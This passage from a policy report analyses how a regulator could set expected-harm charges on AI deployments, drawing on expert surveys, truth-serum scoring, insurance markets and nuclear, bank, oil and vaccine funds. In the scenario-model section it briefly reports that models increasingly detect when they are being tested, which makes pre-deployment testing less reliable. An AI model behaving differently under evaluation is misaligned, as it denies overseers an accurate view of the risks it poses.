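How much higher depends on the size of the loss relative to what society has. If η is 2, as in Weitzman's example, people would pay 1/(1 − x) times the expected loss to avoid an unlikely disaster that would destroy a fraction x of everyone's consumption. A $100bn loss shared evenly among Americans would take about 0.3% of a $30tn economy, so the careful developer's $500m charge should rise by less than $2m. A $5tn loss would justify a charge 20% above expected harm. Losing half of all consumption would justify a charge of twice expected harm, and losing 99% would justify a hundred times.

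Risk aversion therefore matters little for a disaster that a large country can absorb, provided that people share the cost. If the same $100bn fell on a million households and each lost half of what it had to spend, the formula would double the charge. The state could avoid most of this increase by compensating the victims, which spreads the loss over all taxpayers. When a loss threatens the whole economy, nobody is left to share the cost, so the case for a surcharge is much stronger. But the multiple goes to infinity as x approaches 1, so the regulator would again need a floor like Weitzman's.

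Pindyck offers a reason to keep the surcharge modest. Society might face twelve possible catastrophes, such as a climate disaster, a pandemic and nuclear terrorism, and be willing to pay 10% of its output to prevent each one if it were the only threat. Paying that much for all twelve would take 120% of output, so society has to pay less for each. An AI charge set as if AI were the only possible catastrophe would probably be too high.

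Uncertainty about α isn't by itself a good reason for a surcharge. A regulator that averages expected harm over the possible values of α has already allowed for that uncertainty, as when the expected harm came to $65m instead of $28m. Adding a margin for doubt, as an insurer might, would partly count the same uncertainty twice.

### What AI losses show so far

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (July 2026) is the most detailed recent discussion of AI loss sizes. Many of its authors work for insurers, brokers or an AI underwriting company, so they stand to gain if AI insurance grows, although a claim that losses are becoming harder to insure doesn't obviously help them sell it.

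Trout and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious cases under the heading "Signs of Thickening Tails". In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, which the airline later had to honour. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company was suing Google over false claims in its AI search feature, which the company blamed for losing it contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. Families have also brought wrongful death suits against AI companies, and Trout and colleagues estimate that each could settle for millions or tens of millions. They then discuss Anthropic's Mythos models, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when their safeguards are off.

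Incidents seem to be becoming less frequent relative to use. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of AI incidents roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. Trout and colleagues warn that these data are noisy and cover only a short time. If the trend is real, it is good news about m-sized incidents, but it is little evidence about α, because a technology can have fewer accidents and a heavier tail at the same time.

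The cases don't establish that the tail has become heavier, either. Even if α stays the same, the largest loss tends to grow as incidents become more common. If the number of incidents doubled every year for four years, the largest loss in a year would typically grow about sixfold with an α of 1.5 and about twelvefold with an α of 1.1. The increase from a refund to tens of millions of dollars is much larger, but the Air Canada case is famous because it was odd, so its refund doesn't show how large the largest AI loss of 2022 was. Comparing a few well-known cases can't separate a change in α from a change in what people report or litigate.

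The paper's argument about causes is more persuasive. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of customers at once. AI agents also increasingly move money and change software without a person's approval. Both make very large losses more likely. Trout and colleagues conclude only that the distribution of losses "could become heavy-tailed" if little is done to control the extremes. The warning is reasonable, but it gives no reason to choose an α of 1.1 over 1.5, and the average harm is almost four times as large at 1.1.

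Records from other fields don't make up for the shortage of data on large AI losses. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) sorts 10,037 public cyber incidents by the kind of loss they caused, and its categories cover all but one. But it declines to estimate from these records how often AI agents will cause claims. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) finds too little history of AI catastrophes to measure directly how likely many customers are to suffer losses together, so it suggests using cloud outages and faulty software updates as substitutes. Those may be good models for a failure at a large AI provider, but they would be poor ones for an epidemic started with an AI system's help.

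*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, recommends that companies calculate the average loss in the tail only if they have a defensible distribution of losses. Otherwise, they should describe a severe but plausible scenario and ask whether they could withstand it. This is sensible advice for a company that wants to survive a disaster. A regulator could use such a scenario to estimate the size of a harm, but would still need a probability to set a charge.

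## How could a regulator estimate and set the charge?

A regulator has to estimate the probability and size of the harm, but it first has to decide what to charge for. In the $300m example, the developer pays for a year of deployment. The state could instead base the charge on training runs, computing power, usage or revenue. Each choice would give developers a reason to cut back on something different.

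### What to charge for

Faivre and Cen want a tax base that officials can verify from records. If the purpose is to correct behaviour, they also want it to lie close to the harm and to be something the company can reduce. For AI, the bases that are easiest to measure tend to be poor guides to risk:

| Base | How officials would measure it | Where it misses the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Data-centre records | Ignores safeguards, later improvements and who uses the system |
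| Each deployment | Registration | Counts ten users the same as ten million |
| Units of use, such as tokens | Billing records | Misses training and copies that others run |
| All computing power | Cloud bills and meters | Counts harmless work the same as dangerous work |
| Revenue or profit | Company accounts | Charges nothing for a dangerous system given away free |

A charge on training is due before anyone outside the company uses the system, so it can cover theft and accidents inside the company. But the computing power used in training is becoming a worse guide to what a system can do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, such as letting a model do more computation before it answers. A developer could stay just below a size threshold and improve the system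 afterwards. Charging for later training as well would close that loophole but would discourage small companies from adapting a model to their own needs.

A charge per token suits harms that grow with use, such as fraud. Faivre and Cen point out that it would not cover the model's development and might lead large customers to build their own models. A charge on data-centre computing power would cover both training and use, though companies with their own data centres would escape it unless the state charged them too. Neither charge distinguishes a harmless system from a dangerous one that processes the same number of tokens.

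Faivre and Cen suggest taxing unusually high profits to address the dangers of very large models. They concede that such taxes don't price any particular harm, so a profit tax can't replace an expected-harm charge.

Companies can also avoid a charge on training by moving it abroad. A charge on domestic use would be harder to avoid because companies can't move their customers as easily, but it would miss the harm that a system deployed abroad could cause in the regulator's country.

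The best match is probably a charge on each deployment, with a rate that depends on the deployment's risk class and a total that grows with use. A developer that publishes a model's weights would owe the whole amount at the start.

### Trout's indemnity programme

The closest proposal to an expected-harm charge for AI is the government insurance scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). Every developer that trains a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run, and the government would cover disasters that private insurers can't. Trout says the scheme can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax. Because the developer receives cover in return, it doesn't pay twice for the same expected harm. No government could pay for human extinction, so the cover is limited.

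Trout recommends a fee that depends on "effective compute", the number of calculations in the training run multiplied by a factor for algorithmic efficiency. A government agency would put a value on the harm in each of several disaster scenarios, and surveyed experts would estimate the probabilities. For example, a 1% chance of losing $100bn and a 0.01% chance of losing $5tn would give a fee of $1.5bn.

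The survey would take place regularly, perhaps every year, and the fee scale would stay fixed until the next one. Developers and independent experts would estimate how likely an AI trained with a given amount of computing power is to cause a given disaster within a given time. Developers could train a new frontier model only if they had taken part in the latest survey. This would let the state use what developers know without making them reveal the technical details behind it.

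Trout proposes spending part of the fees on safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many contributors. The programme would have an expiry date or would gradually return responsibility to private companies.

Trout wants the fee to encourage care, but a fee that depends only on computing power would be a poor incentive. Suppose ten similar developers each pay $1bn, and one of them spends $300m to halve its risk. The average expected harm falls to $950m, so every developer's fee falls by $50m at the next survey. The careful developer has spent $300m to save $50m, while its nine rivals save $450m between them. The survey questions could cover each company's system separately, but far fewer experts would know enough to answer them.

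### Rewards for honest answers

An agency can't wait for a disaster to find out which experts were right, so Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum to set their rewards. This scoring method comes from Prelec's *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (2004). Each respondent answers a question and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Respondents score higher when their predictions are accurate and when their own answer is more common than the group predicted.

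*A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013) gives the example of an answer that half of the respondents choose. The answer earns a high score if they had predicted 25% on average, because it is then surprisingly common, and a low score if they had predicted 75%. Prelec's formula scores an answer as the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric average of its predicted shares, which gives 0.69 in the first case and −0.41 in the second.

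To see why honesty pays, suppose a survey asks whether the annual chance of a $100bn disaster is closer to 1% or 0.1%. The experts all start by thinking the two equally likely, and then each sees some private evidence. If the true figure is 1%, half of them see something alarming. If it is 0.1%, only a tenth do. An alarmed expert now thinks 1% is five times as likely as 0.1%, and predicts that 43% of the group will answer "1%". The other experts predict 24%. If everyone else is honest, the scores for the two answers are:

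| Answer | Score if 1% is true | Score if 0.1% is true | Average an alarmed expert expects | Average another expert expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1%" | +0.43 | −0.95 | +0.20 | −0.45 |
| "0.1%" | −0.27 | +0.20 | −0.19 | +0.03 |

Both kinds of expert do best by telling the truth. The alarmed expert expects to be in a minority, but expects that minority to be larger than the other experts predict. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016) gives this as the intuition behind the method in general.

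Respondents do best by answering honestly only if they expect enough of the others to do the same. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, calls the need for a large group a major drawback, but *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) notes that Prelec also gave a formula for groups as small as three. The method also assumes that respondents started with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. That is a strange assumption for AI risk, where an optimistic developer and a worried regulator may read the same evidence and still disagree.

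### The developers' motive to understate risk

The scoring method also relies on respondents caring only about their scores, but developers have to pay the fee. Suppose the agency averages the answers of 100 respondents. A developer that answers "0.1%" instead of "1%" lowers the average by 0.009 percentage points, which cuts its fee for a $100bn disaster by $9m. In the example, lying lowers an alarmed developer's score by about 0.39 points on average, so the developer is better off answering honestly only if it values each point at more than about $23m.

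Trout accepts that the rewards might have to be enormous. But at $23m per point, an independent expert who honestly answered "1%" could lose more than $20m if few others agreed. The agency would have to use a much smaller dollar amount per point for independent experts than for developers.

Trout would instead leave out a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer then gains nothing directly by understating the risk, and a low answer would only help its rivals. But a high answer would raise its rivals' fees, so the rule might encourage exaggeration. Developers could also agree that they will all give low answers. Trout would fine them heavily for colluding and reward whistleblowers.

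Independent experts would make up the great majority of respondents, so that everyone could expect most answers to be honest. This protects the survey from developers' lies, but it also gives the developers' knowledge little weight. If five developers correctly answered "1%" and 95 outsiders answered "0.1%", the average would be 0.145%, and the fee would be $145m instead of $1bn.

### Honest answers and accurate ones

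There is little evidence that the method works in practice. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) reviews its use in surveys of what people would pay for various goods, and finds very few applications. Answers in such surveys often differ from what respondents would do with real money. In one study, the method removed this bias for only one of the goods tested. A more encouraging study, by Weaver and Prelec in 2013, suggested that the method worked better than asking people to take a solemn oath.

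Researchers have also tried the method on chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting, according to MIT's *Bayesian truth serum* page. In all three, somebody can eventually check at least some of the answers, which is rarely possible for an AI catastrophe. Lehmann sees theoretical reasons to try the method for long-term forecasts and risk estimates, but suggests that simpler methods may be easier to test and use. Trout also says more tests are needed.

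Even a survey that made everyone honest might not produce a good estimate, because the method compares the experts' answers only with one another. Suppose 30% of experts would feel alarmed whether the true risk was 1% or 0.1%. If they all knew this, they would all predict that 30% would report alarm, and every answer would score zero. The average would give the share of experts who felt alarmed but no information about the risk. If they wrongly believed that their evidence was informative, they could answer honestly, score well and all be wrong.

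A truth serum is therefore most useful when people know something and have a reason to hide it. For instance, a developer may know that its safeguards failed an internal test, but nobody has the same kind of knowledge about how many criminals would exploit the failure or how far the damage would spread.

### Scenario models

A regulator could instead divide a disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable criminal group tries to attack the banking system this year. If it tries, there is a 25% chance that the AI system can give the group help it couldn't get elsewhere, then a 40% chance that the safeguards fail, and then a 50% chance that the attack causes $100bn of harm. Multiplying the four probabilities gives a 1% chance of $100bn of harm, so the charge would be $1bn.

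Small errors also multiply. If all four estimates are twice their true values, the true risk is 0.06% and the charge should be $62.5m. If they are all half their true values, the risk is 16% and the charge should be $16bn. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel out, but someone who is too pessimistic about one step may well be too pessimistic about the others. Each estimate also has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. For example, a group that can get useful help from the system is probably better than average at defeating its safeguards.

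Unlike a survey that asks for a single number, a scenario model shows how much a precaution is worth. If a new filter cuts the chance that the safeguards fail from 40% to 20%, the charge should halve. The regulator can take some of these figures from tests, but Bengio and colleagues warn that testing before deployment has become less reliable, partly because models more often detect when they are being tested. Adding up scenarios also leaves out any disaster that nobody thought of.

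### Prices from insurers and investors

Prices are attractive as evidence because people lose money if they get them wrong. But an insurer's premium depends only on the losses that the policy covers. In the earlier distribution, every incident does at least $10m of harm. If a policy has a limit of $50m, the average payout per incident is about $21m when the tail index α is 1.5, and about $25m when it is 1.1. The premium would therefore be only slightly higher in the second case, although the right charge is almost four times as high.

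The price of a catastrophe bond can help a regulator estimate the chance of rarer, larger losses. Investors in these bonds lend money at a high rate of interest and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. Suppose they ask for three percentage points above the safe rate on a $1bn bond, all of which they would lose if a $100bn AI disaster happened this year. If the chance of that disaster is 1%, about one point covers their expected loss and the other two pay them for bearing the risk. A regulator that treated the whole 3% as the probability would set the charge at three times the right level. Investors would probably use scenario models themselves, so their price might not be independent evidence.

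In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount, such as $1, if an event happens. The prices can help estimate the chance of ordinary events but are less useful for rare ones. Suppose a contract on a disaster within five years costs one cent, although the true chance is only 0.1%. To profit from this mistake, a trader would have to tie up 99 cents for five years to earn at most one cent. A savings account would normally pay more, so the price could stay too high. A contract on human extinction would be worthless, as would insurance against it, because no one would be left to collect.

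Basing the charge on a market price would also give developers a reason to manipulate that price. If each percentage point in the price added $1bn a year to a developer's charges, the developer could afford to spend a lot to push it down. A regulator could more safely use market prices to check an estimate than to set the charge directly.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent surveys of expert opinion on AI harm. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Of the 272 participants from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

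The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, and experts assessed only the ones they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100bn of financial loss, or other comparable damage, such as a global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, once assuming business as usual and once assuming that organizations and governments took practical, cost-effective precautions.

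Some of the average estimates were:

| Kind of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks averaged at least 10%. With precautions, only five stayed above 10%, though none fell below 5%. A regulator can't simply add these figures, because one catastrophe could belong to several categories.

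The experts disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. Saeri and colleagues give a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, but this measures uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of individual answers. The experts' overall severity ratings were fairly similar, but they differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, which is the figure a charge has to depend on.

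The panel may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey of AI risks could be unusually worried about them, and Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. Estimates on forecasting platforms were within a factor of ten of the panel's, which is close enough to help set priorities but too imprecise for setting a tax rate.

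Participants in forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities of a catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, but the tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, in one case as about 800 million deaths. If death tolls followed a Pareto distribution with an α of 1, a disaster 800 times as deadly would be 800 times rarer. The panel's 21.5% would then correspond to 0.027%, which is within the tournaments' range. The comparison is rough because the panel also counted catastrophes that killed nobody, but the two groups may disagree less than they appear to.

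A published survey could also interfere with Trout's scheme, because the truth serum works only if experts predict the group's answers from their own evidence. Trout would therefore forbid participants to survey one another shortly beforehand, but anyone can now look up the average answers of Saeri's panel. The Delphi method deliberately shows experts what the others think, which the truth serum requires them to guess.

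### From a probability to a charge

The panel estimated the risk from AI as a whole, but a regulator has to charge for one deployment. Starting from the interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities, it might make these assumptions:

1. The panel's average is right, and business as usual continues.
2. The risk is the same in each of the five years, which makes it 3.6% to 5.9% a year.
3. Every catastrophe does exactly $100bn of harm, the lowest financial loss in the definition, even if the harm consists of deaths or lost freedoms.
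4. None of this harm would happen without AI deployments, and each deployment causes it in proportion to its use.
5. The deployment accounts for 10% of all use.
6. Other kinds of risk, and harms below $100bn, don't count.

Expected harm from all deployments is then $3.6bn to $5.9bn a year, and the charge for this one is $360m to $590m. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Change | Charge per year |
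|---|---|
| No change | $360m to $590m |
| Harm starts at $100bn, with α at 1.5 and a $100tn cap | $1.1bn to $1.7bn |
| Harm starts at $100bn, with α at 1.1 and a $100tn cap | $2.2bn to $3.6bn |
| The deployment accounts for 1% of use | $36m to $59m |
| The panel's probabilities are ten times too high | $34m to $53m |

The highest charge in the table is about a hundred times the lowest, but the top of the published interval is less than twice the bottom. A regulator that reported only the interval would make its charge look far more precise than it was. The fourth assumption may be the weakest, because a small deployment with few safeguards could easily be more dangerous than a popular one with many.

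The same method gives a rough discount for precautions. At the panel's averages, the charge would be about $470m with business as usual and $250m with practical precautions, a difference of $220m. A discount of that size wouldn't persuade a developer to spend $300m on precautions. The precautions the panel considered also include those that governments take, so a single developer might deserve a smaller discount.

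### What a near miss reveals

Disasters are too rare to correct these estimates quickly, but near misses may be more common. Suppose the regulator thinks a 1% and a 0.1% annual risk are equally likely, so it charges $550m for a possible $100bn disaster. If there are ten near misses for every disaster, the chance of a near miss each year is 10% if the risk is 1%, and 1% if the risk is 0.1%. After a single near miss, the 1% estimate is 91% likely to be right, and the charge should rise to about $920m. After ten years without a near miss, that estimate is only 28% likely to be right, and the charge should fall to $350m, whereas ten years without a disaster would barely change the charge.

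The ten-to-one ratio is a guess, and it matters a lot. If safeguards stop an attack at the last moment, the attack shows both that people are trying and that the safeguards work. A regulator with a scenario model could raise its estimate for the first step and lower the one for the third, instead of simply raising the charge. In Trout's scheme, the fee wouldn't change until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

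Developers would usually be the first to know about a near miss, and many would keep quiet if reporting one raised their charge by $370m a year. The regulator could instead spread the increase over every system with the same weakness, or charge a developer much more for a near miss that it had concealed. Spreading the increase would reward developers less for having fewer near misses than their rivals, but that may be worth accepting to get the information.

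### Pressure from industry

Developers could also try to lower the charge by influencing the regulator. Faivre and Cen expect AI companies to have an advantage because they are rich and technically sophisticated, while the people a tax would protect are numerous and scattered. Companies might ask for exemptions, credits or a narrower base. Established companies might even support a charge that fell mainly on smaller rivals. Faivre and Cen cite evidence that companies that lobby tend to pay lower effective tax rates.

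A charge for rare disasters is especially vulnerable to pressure because it is hard to prove an estimate wrong. If a developer persuades the regulator that the risk in the $300m example is 0.5% instead of 1%, it saves $500m a year on a careless deployment, and there will probably be no disaster for decades in either case. A regulator funded by the charge would have a reason to overestimate the risk, and so would politicians after a frightening incident.

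A survey makes lobbying harder because a company would have to influence many experts instead of a few officials. But in Trout's scheme, the government still chooses the questions and puts a value on each disaster. Halving that value would halve the fee, even if the experts answered honestly. Publishing the assumptions behind each charge, as in the list above, would at least let outsiders see which one had changed and ask why. A separate body could make the estimates, so that neither the officials who collect the money nor the companies that pay it would control the amount.

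## How have charges for rare disasters worked in other industries?

US law makes nuclear power companies, banks, oil companies and vaccine makers pay towards losses that may never happen. Congress mainly wanted a reliable source of money for victims and depositors. Making companies more careful was a secondary aim, and most of the payments depend little on how careful a company is.

| Industry | What operators pay | Does the rate follow risk? | Who pays beyond the fund? | Largest test |
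|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A premium for $500m of cover, and up to $158m per reactor after an accident at any plant | The premium does, partly | Congress decides | Three Mile Island, 1979: about $71m |
| Banking | A yearly premium on the bank's liabilities | Yes | Surviving banks, with Treasury loans if necessary | 2008–10: the fund fell below zero |
| Oil | Nine cents a barrel | No | Claims wait for more revenue | Deepwater Horizon, 2010: BP paid more than $60bn itself |
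| Vaccines | 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented | Not since 1997 | Claims wait for more revenue | No comparable disaster |

### A fee based on reactor size

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 was meant to encourage private companies to build nuclear plants. Owners bought private insurance, and the government promised to cover up to $500m of damage beyond it in return for a yearly indemnity fee. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *§ 140.7 Fees* sets a top rate of $30 per thousand kilowatts of thermal capacity. At that rate, a reactor with 3m kilowatts would pay $90,000 a year for $500m of cover. That would be a fair price if the chance of losing the whole $500m were about 1 in 5,600 a year.

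Trout criticizes this fee because it depends only on capacity. An owner could lower the fee by choosing a smaller reactor at the design stage, but not by running the reactor more safely. The fee is a flat charge, like the one in Shavell's model.

Large operating reactors now usually pay only $100 to $1,000 a year under this schedule. Doane (2021), in *United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act*, explains that the industry's own cover has effectively replaced the government's for these reactors since 1982. Small reactors can still owe the $30 rate.

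Owners' safety studies make it possible to compare the old fee with expected harm. As chairman of the NRC, Hanson (2021), in *SECY-21-0072*, approved a draft report to Congress that lists the costliest accident in the studies for five plants. Multiplying each cost by its estimated probability gives:

| Reactor | Cost of the accident | Chance per year | Expected harm per year | Fee at the $30 rate |
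|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian Point 2 | $42.2bn | 1 in 1.5 million | $27,000 | $96,000 |
| Nine Mile Point 2 | $10.9bn | 1 in 147,000 | $74,000 | $104,000 |
| Waterford 3 | $29.7bn | 1 in 532,000 | $56,000 | $111,000 |

The fee would be almost the same for Indian Point 2 and Nine Mile Point 2, although expected harm is nearly three times as high at Nine Mile Point 2. The draft's highest expected harm is about $409,000 a year at Fermi 2, based on a $56.8bn accident with a 1 in 139,000 chance of happening each year. These figures leave out smaller accidents, so a full expected-harm charge would be higher.

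The probabilities could also be far too low. Hanson's draft puts the damage from the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan at $200bn. The world's reactors had operated for roughly 15,000 reactor-years by then, so one such accident in that time averages about $13m per reactor-year, more than thirty times the Fermi figure. US reactors may well be safer, and one accident is weak evidence about a probability. Still, even with decades of operation and detailed engineering studies to draw on, a regulator could defend charges that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

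### Payments after an accident

For large reactors, the money for victims now comes in two layers. The owner of each site buys $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to a limit for each reactor. Federal regulations (eCFR, August 2026) set that limit at $158.026m per accident, of which at most $24.714m is due in any one year. With 95 reactors and a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide about $16.3bn, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

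The scheme reduces the judgment-proof problem because each owner has to show every year that it could pay its share, through a bond, a letter of credit, money in escrow or suitable accounts. If an owner still fails to pay, the NRC can pay on its behalf, claim its property as security and suspend its licence.

However, the owner that causes an accident pays no more per reactor than the others. Suppose an accident does $10bn of harm. Insurance pays the first $500m and reactor owners share the remaining $9.5bn at $100m per reactor, so a company with one reactor pays 1% of the harm. Once damage reaches the overall limit, the company pays nothing more in damages for an even larger accident. Hanson's draft similarly argues that government cover leaves owners with less reason to prevent large releases than small ones.

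A nuclear accident would destroy the owner's reactor, so the owner has a strong reason to prevent one. But once the reactor is lost, the owner has less to gain from keeping the radiation away from its neighbours. The state therefore has to rely more on safety rules for precautions such as containment vents, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered some plants to improve after Fukushima.

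The first layer worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025) reports that insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and later paid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71m, roughly half of the $140m then available. However, the last lawsuit didn't end until 2003.

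No US accident has used the second layer. An accident as costly as Fukushima could exhaust it, and Congress would then have to decide whether to provide more money and where to get it. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit would rise to $47.8bn if three reactors at one site released radiation, as at Fukushima. That is still well below the cost of Fukushima, which the Service puts at more than $90bn based on media reports. Victims might also have to wait for compensation, because an owner paying $24.7m a year would take more than six years to pay its full share.

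Critics call the liability limit a subsidy, and its size depends on how likely a disaster is. For the worst accident modelled at Fermi, the expected harm above the $16.3bn limit is about $290,000 a year. At a rate of one Fukushima per 15,000 reactor-years, it is about $12m a year per reactor. Supporters reply that the scheme gives victims a more certain and possibly faster source of payment than ordinary lawsuits. That can be true even if the limit is a subsidy, because how victims are compensated is a separate question from what owners pay for risk.

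### Charges that stop when the fund is full

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays depositors, normally up to $250,000 each, when a US bank fails. It has charged riskier banks more since 1993. Under the schedule that took effect in 2023, banks pay between 2.5 and 42 cents a year for each $100 of their assessment base, which is roughly their liabilities. A bank with a $10bn base pays between $2.5m and $42m a year. Because riskier banks pay more, deposit insurance is the closest of the four to a care-sensitive charge.

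For years, though, risk hardly affected what most banks paid for deposit insurance. Once the insurance fund reached 1.25% of insured deposits, the law largely prevented the FDIC from charging banks it considered sound. As a result, more than 90% of banks paid nothing between 1996 and 2006, when many were making the loans that later failed.

The FDIC's deposit insurance fund held about $52bn at the end of 2007 and had a deficit of about $21bn two years later. To raise cash, the FDIC imposed a special charge and made banks prepay three years of premiums, about $46bn. Insured depositors lost nothing, but banks faced the largest charges when they were least able to pay them.

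In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed within days of each other. The government protected all their deposits, including those above the insurance limit. The FDIC estimated that this extra protection cost about $16bn and charged other large banks for it based on their uninsured deposits. Surviving banks again paid for risks the failed banks had taken, but this time the charge was based on one of the things that had made those banks vulnerable.

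Premiums have since rebuilt the fund, which held $150.1bn in the third quarter of 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). By mid-2026 it had reached 1.48% of insured deposits (FDIC, 2026). The legal minimum is 1.35%, and the FDIC has kept its longer-term target at 2% for 2026 (regreport.info, *2% designated reserve ratio continued for FDIC insurance fund*, 2025).

The oil tax has also stopped and started for reasons unrelated to risk. It finances a fund that pays for cleaning up spills and compensates victims when the company responsible doesn't. Congress let the tax lapse from 1995 to 2006. From 2017, the rate was nine cents a barrel, under a law due to expire at the end of 2025. Refiners pay the same rate regardless of how safe the tanker carrying the oil is.

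When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the federal oil spill fund could spend at most $1bn on any one incident. The law also limited BP's liability for economic and environmental damages to $75m on top of cleanup costs, unless it had been grossly negligent or broken safety rules. BP waived the limit and paid more than $60bn in total, so victims were well compensated largely because BP was rich.

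Vaccine makers pay a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease a vaccine prevents, so the tax on the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine is $2.25. The money compensates people with recognized vaccine injuries, who don't have to prove the maker was at fault. The rates originally reflected differences in risk. Until 1997, the tax was $4.56 on a dose of the combined vaccine that covers whooping cough and 29 cents on a dose of polio vaccine. Congress then replaced these rates with the single 75-cent rate, which is simpler but doesn't account for how often each vaccine leads to claims.

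The vaccine fund has paid out about $5bn and still has several billion, which is a good record for compensation. But it pays for a fairly steady flow of individual injuries, so its record doesn't show whether the tax could cover a rare disaster. The pandemic didn't show this either, because a separate government programme covered most Covid-19 vaccine injuries during that time.

Filling a fund and charging for expected harm can require very different payments. In the $300m example, a careful developer pays $500m a year. If the state wanted a $10bn fund and stopped charging when it was full, the developer would pay nothing after twenty years without a disaster, even though expected harm would still be $500m a year. An expected-harm charge has to continue even when the fund looks unnecessarily large, which politicians may find hard to defend.

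### Did operators become more careful?

Some of the best evidence comes from underground fuel tanks at petrol stations. Many US states ran funds that paid for cleaning up leaks and charged owners little or nothing extra for a dangerous tank, while private insurers charged more for tanks that were more likely to leak. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) found that after Michigan ended its state fund and owners turned to private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20%, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years.

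This directly supports care-sensitive pricing, but the conditions were favourable. Leaks were common, tanks had visible features such as age and construction, and owners could replace the worst tanks. An insurer could learn from thousands of claims which tanks should get a discount.

The evidence for banks is less direct. *How Do Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting?* (Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven, 2003) compared 56 countries during the 1990s. Deposit insurance tended to encourage banks to shift risk onto the insurer, but less where it had features such as risk-based premiums, coverage limits or losses shared with depositors. Countries that adopt these features may also have better bank supervisors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of premiums.

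The oil tax and the current vaccine tax are flat charges, so there is little reason to expect them to affect how careful companies are. Oil spills became less common after 1990, but the law that brought the spill fund into operation also made liability stricter and required double hulls on tankers. Either change is a more likely cause of the decline than a tax of a few cents a barrel.

Nuclear insurers take safety into account when they set premiums. According to Hanson's draft, they consider each reactor's type, containment and operating record, though its size and location usually affect the premium most. But premiums are too small for a discount to pay for much safety equipment. The NRC puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1m in 2025, so even if an excellent record halved it, the owner would save only about $550,000 a year.

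The insurers also set aside about three quarters of the premiums and return part of them after ten years if the industry has had few claims. In 2018 they returned about $53m, or 92% of the money set aside from 2008. The refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so an owner that improves its own plant receives only a small share of the benefit. The refund may still encourage owners to watch one another.

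### Trout's nuclear precedent

Trout regards nuclear power as a successful model for AI. He proposes limited liability and compulsory insurance for AI developers, who alone would be liable for the most serious AI accidents, without proof of fault. He supports insurance less because of premium discounts than because nuclear insurers also give plant owners safety advice and employ engineers to inspect their plants.

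The nuclear industry inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which owners must join to belong to their mutual insurer. When one company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took those warnings to the company's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. Most insurance discounts would have had less effect.

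But the mutual insurer in this example mainly covers damage to the owners' own plants. NRC says this mutual is the only provider of the $1.06bn of insurance that each site must carry to stabilize and clean up a damaged reactor. The insurers that cover harm to the public have less at stake, because they lose at most about $500m per site, whether the harm is $1bn or $200bn. An AI disaster might not damage the developer's own property, so an AI insurer might have no comparable reason to press for safety.

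It is also hard to know how much insurers contributed to nuclear safety, because the NRC licenses every plant, keeps inspectors on site and can close it. The industry founded its institute in 1979 because of Three Mile Island, more than twenty years after the Price-Anderson Act. Trout says that insurance should complement regulation, not replace it. The nuclear record supports that claim, but it can't show that insurers would do as well without a strong regulator.

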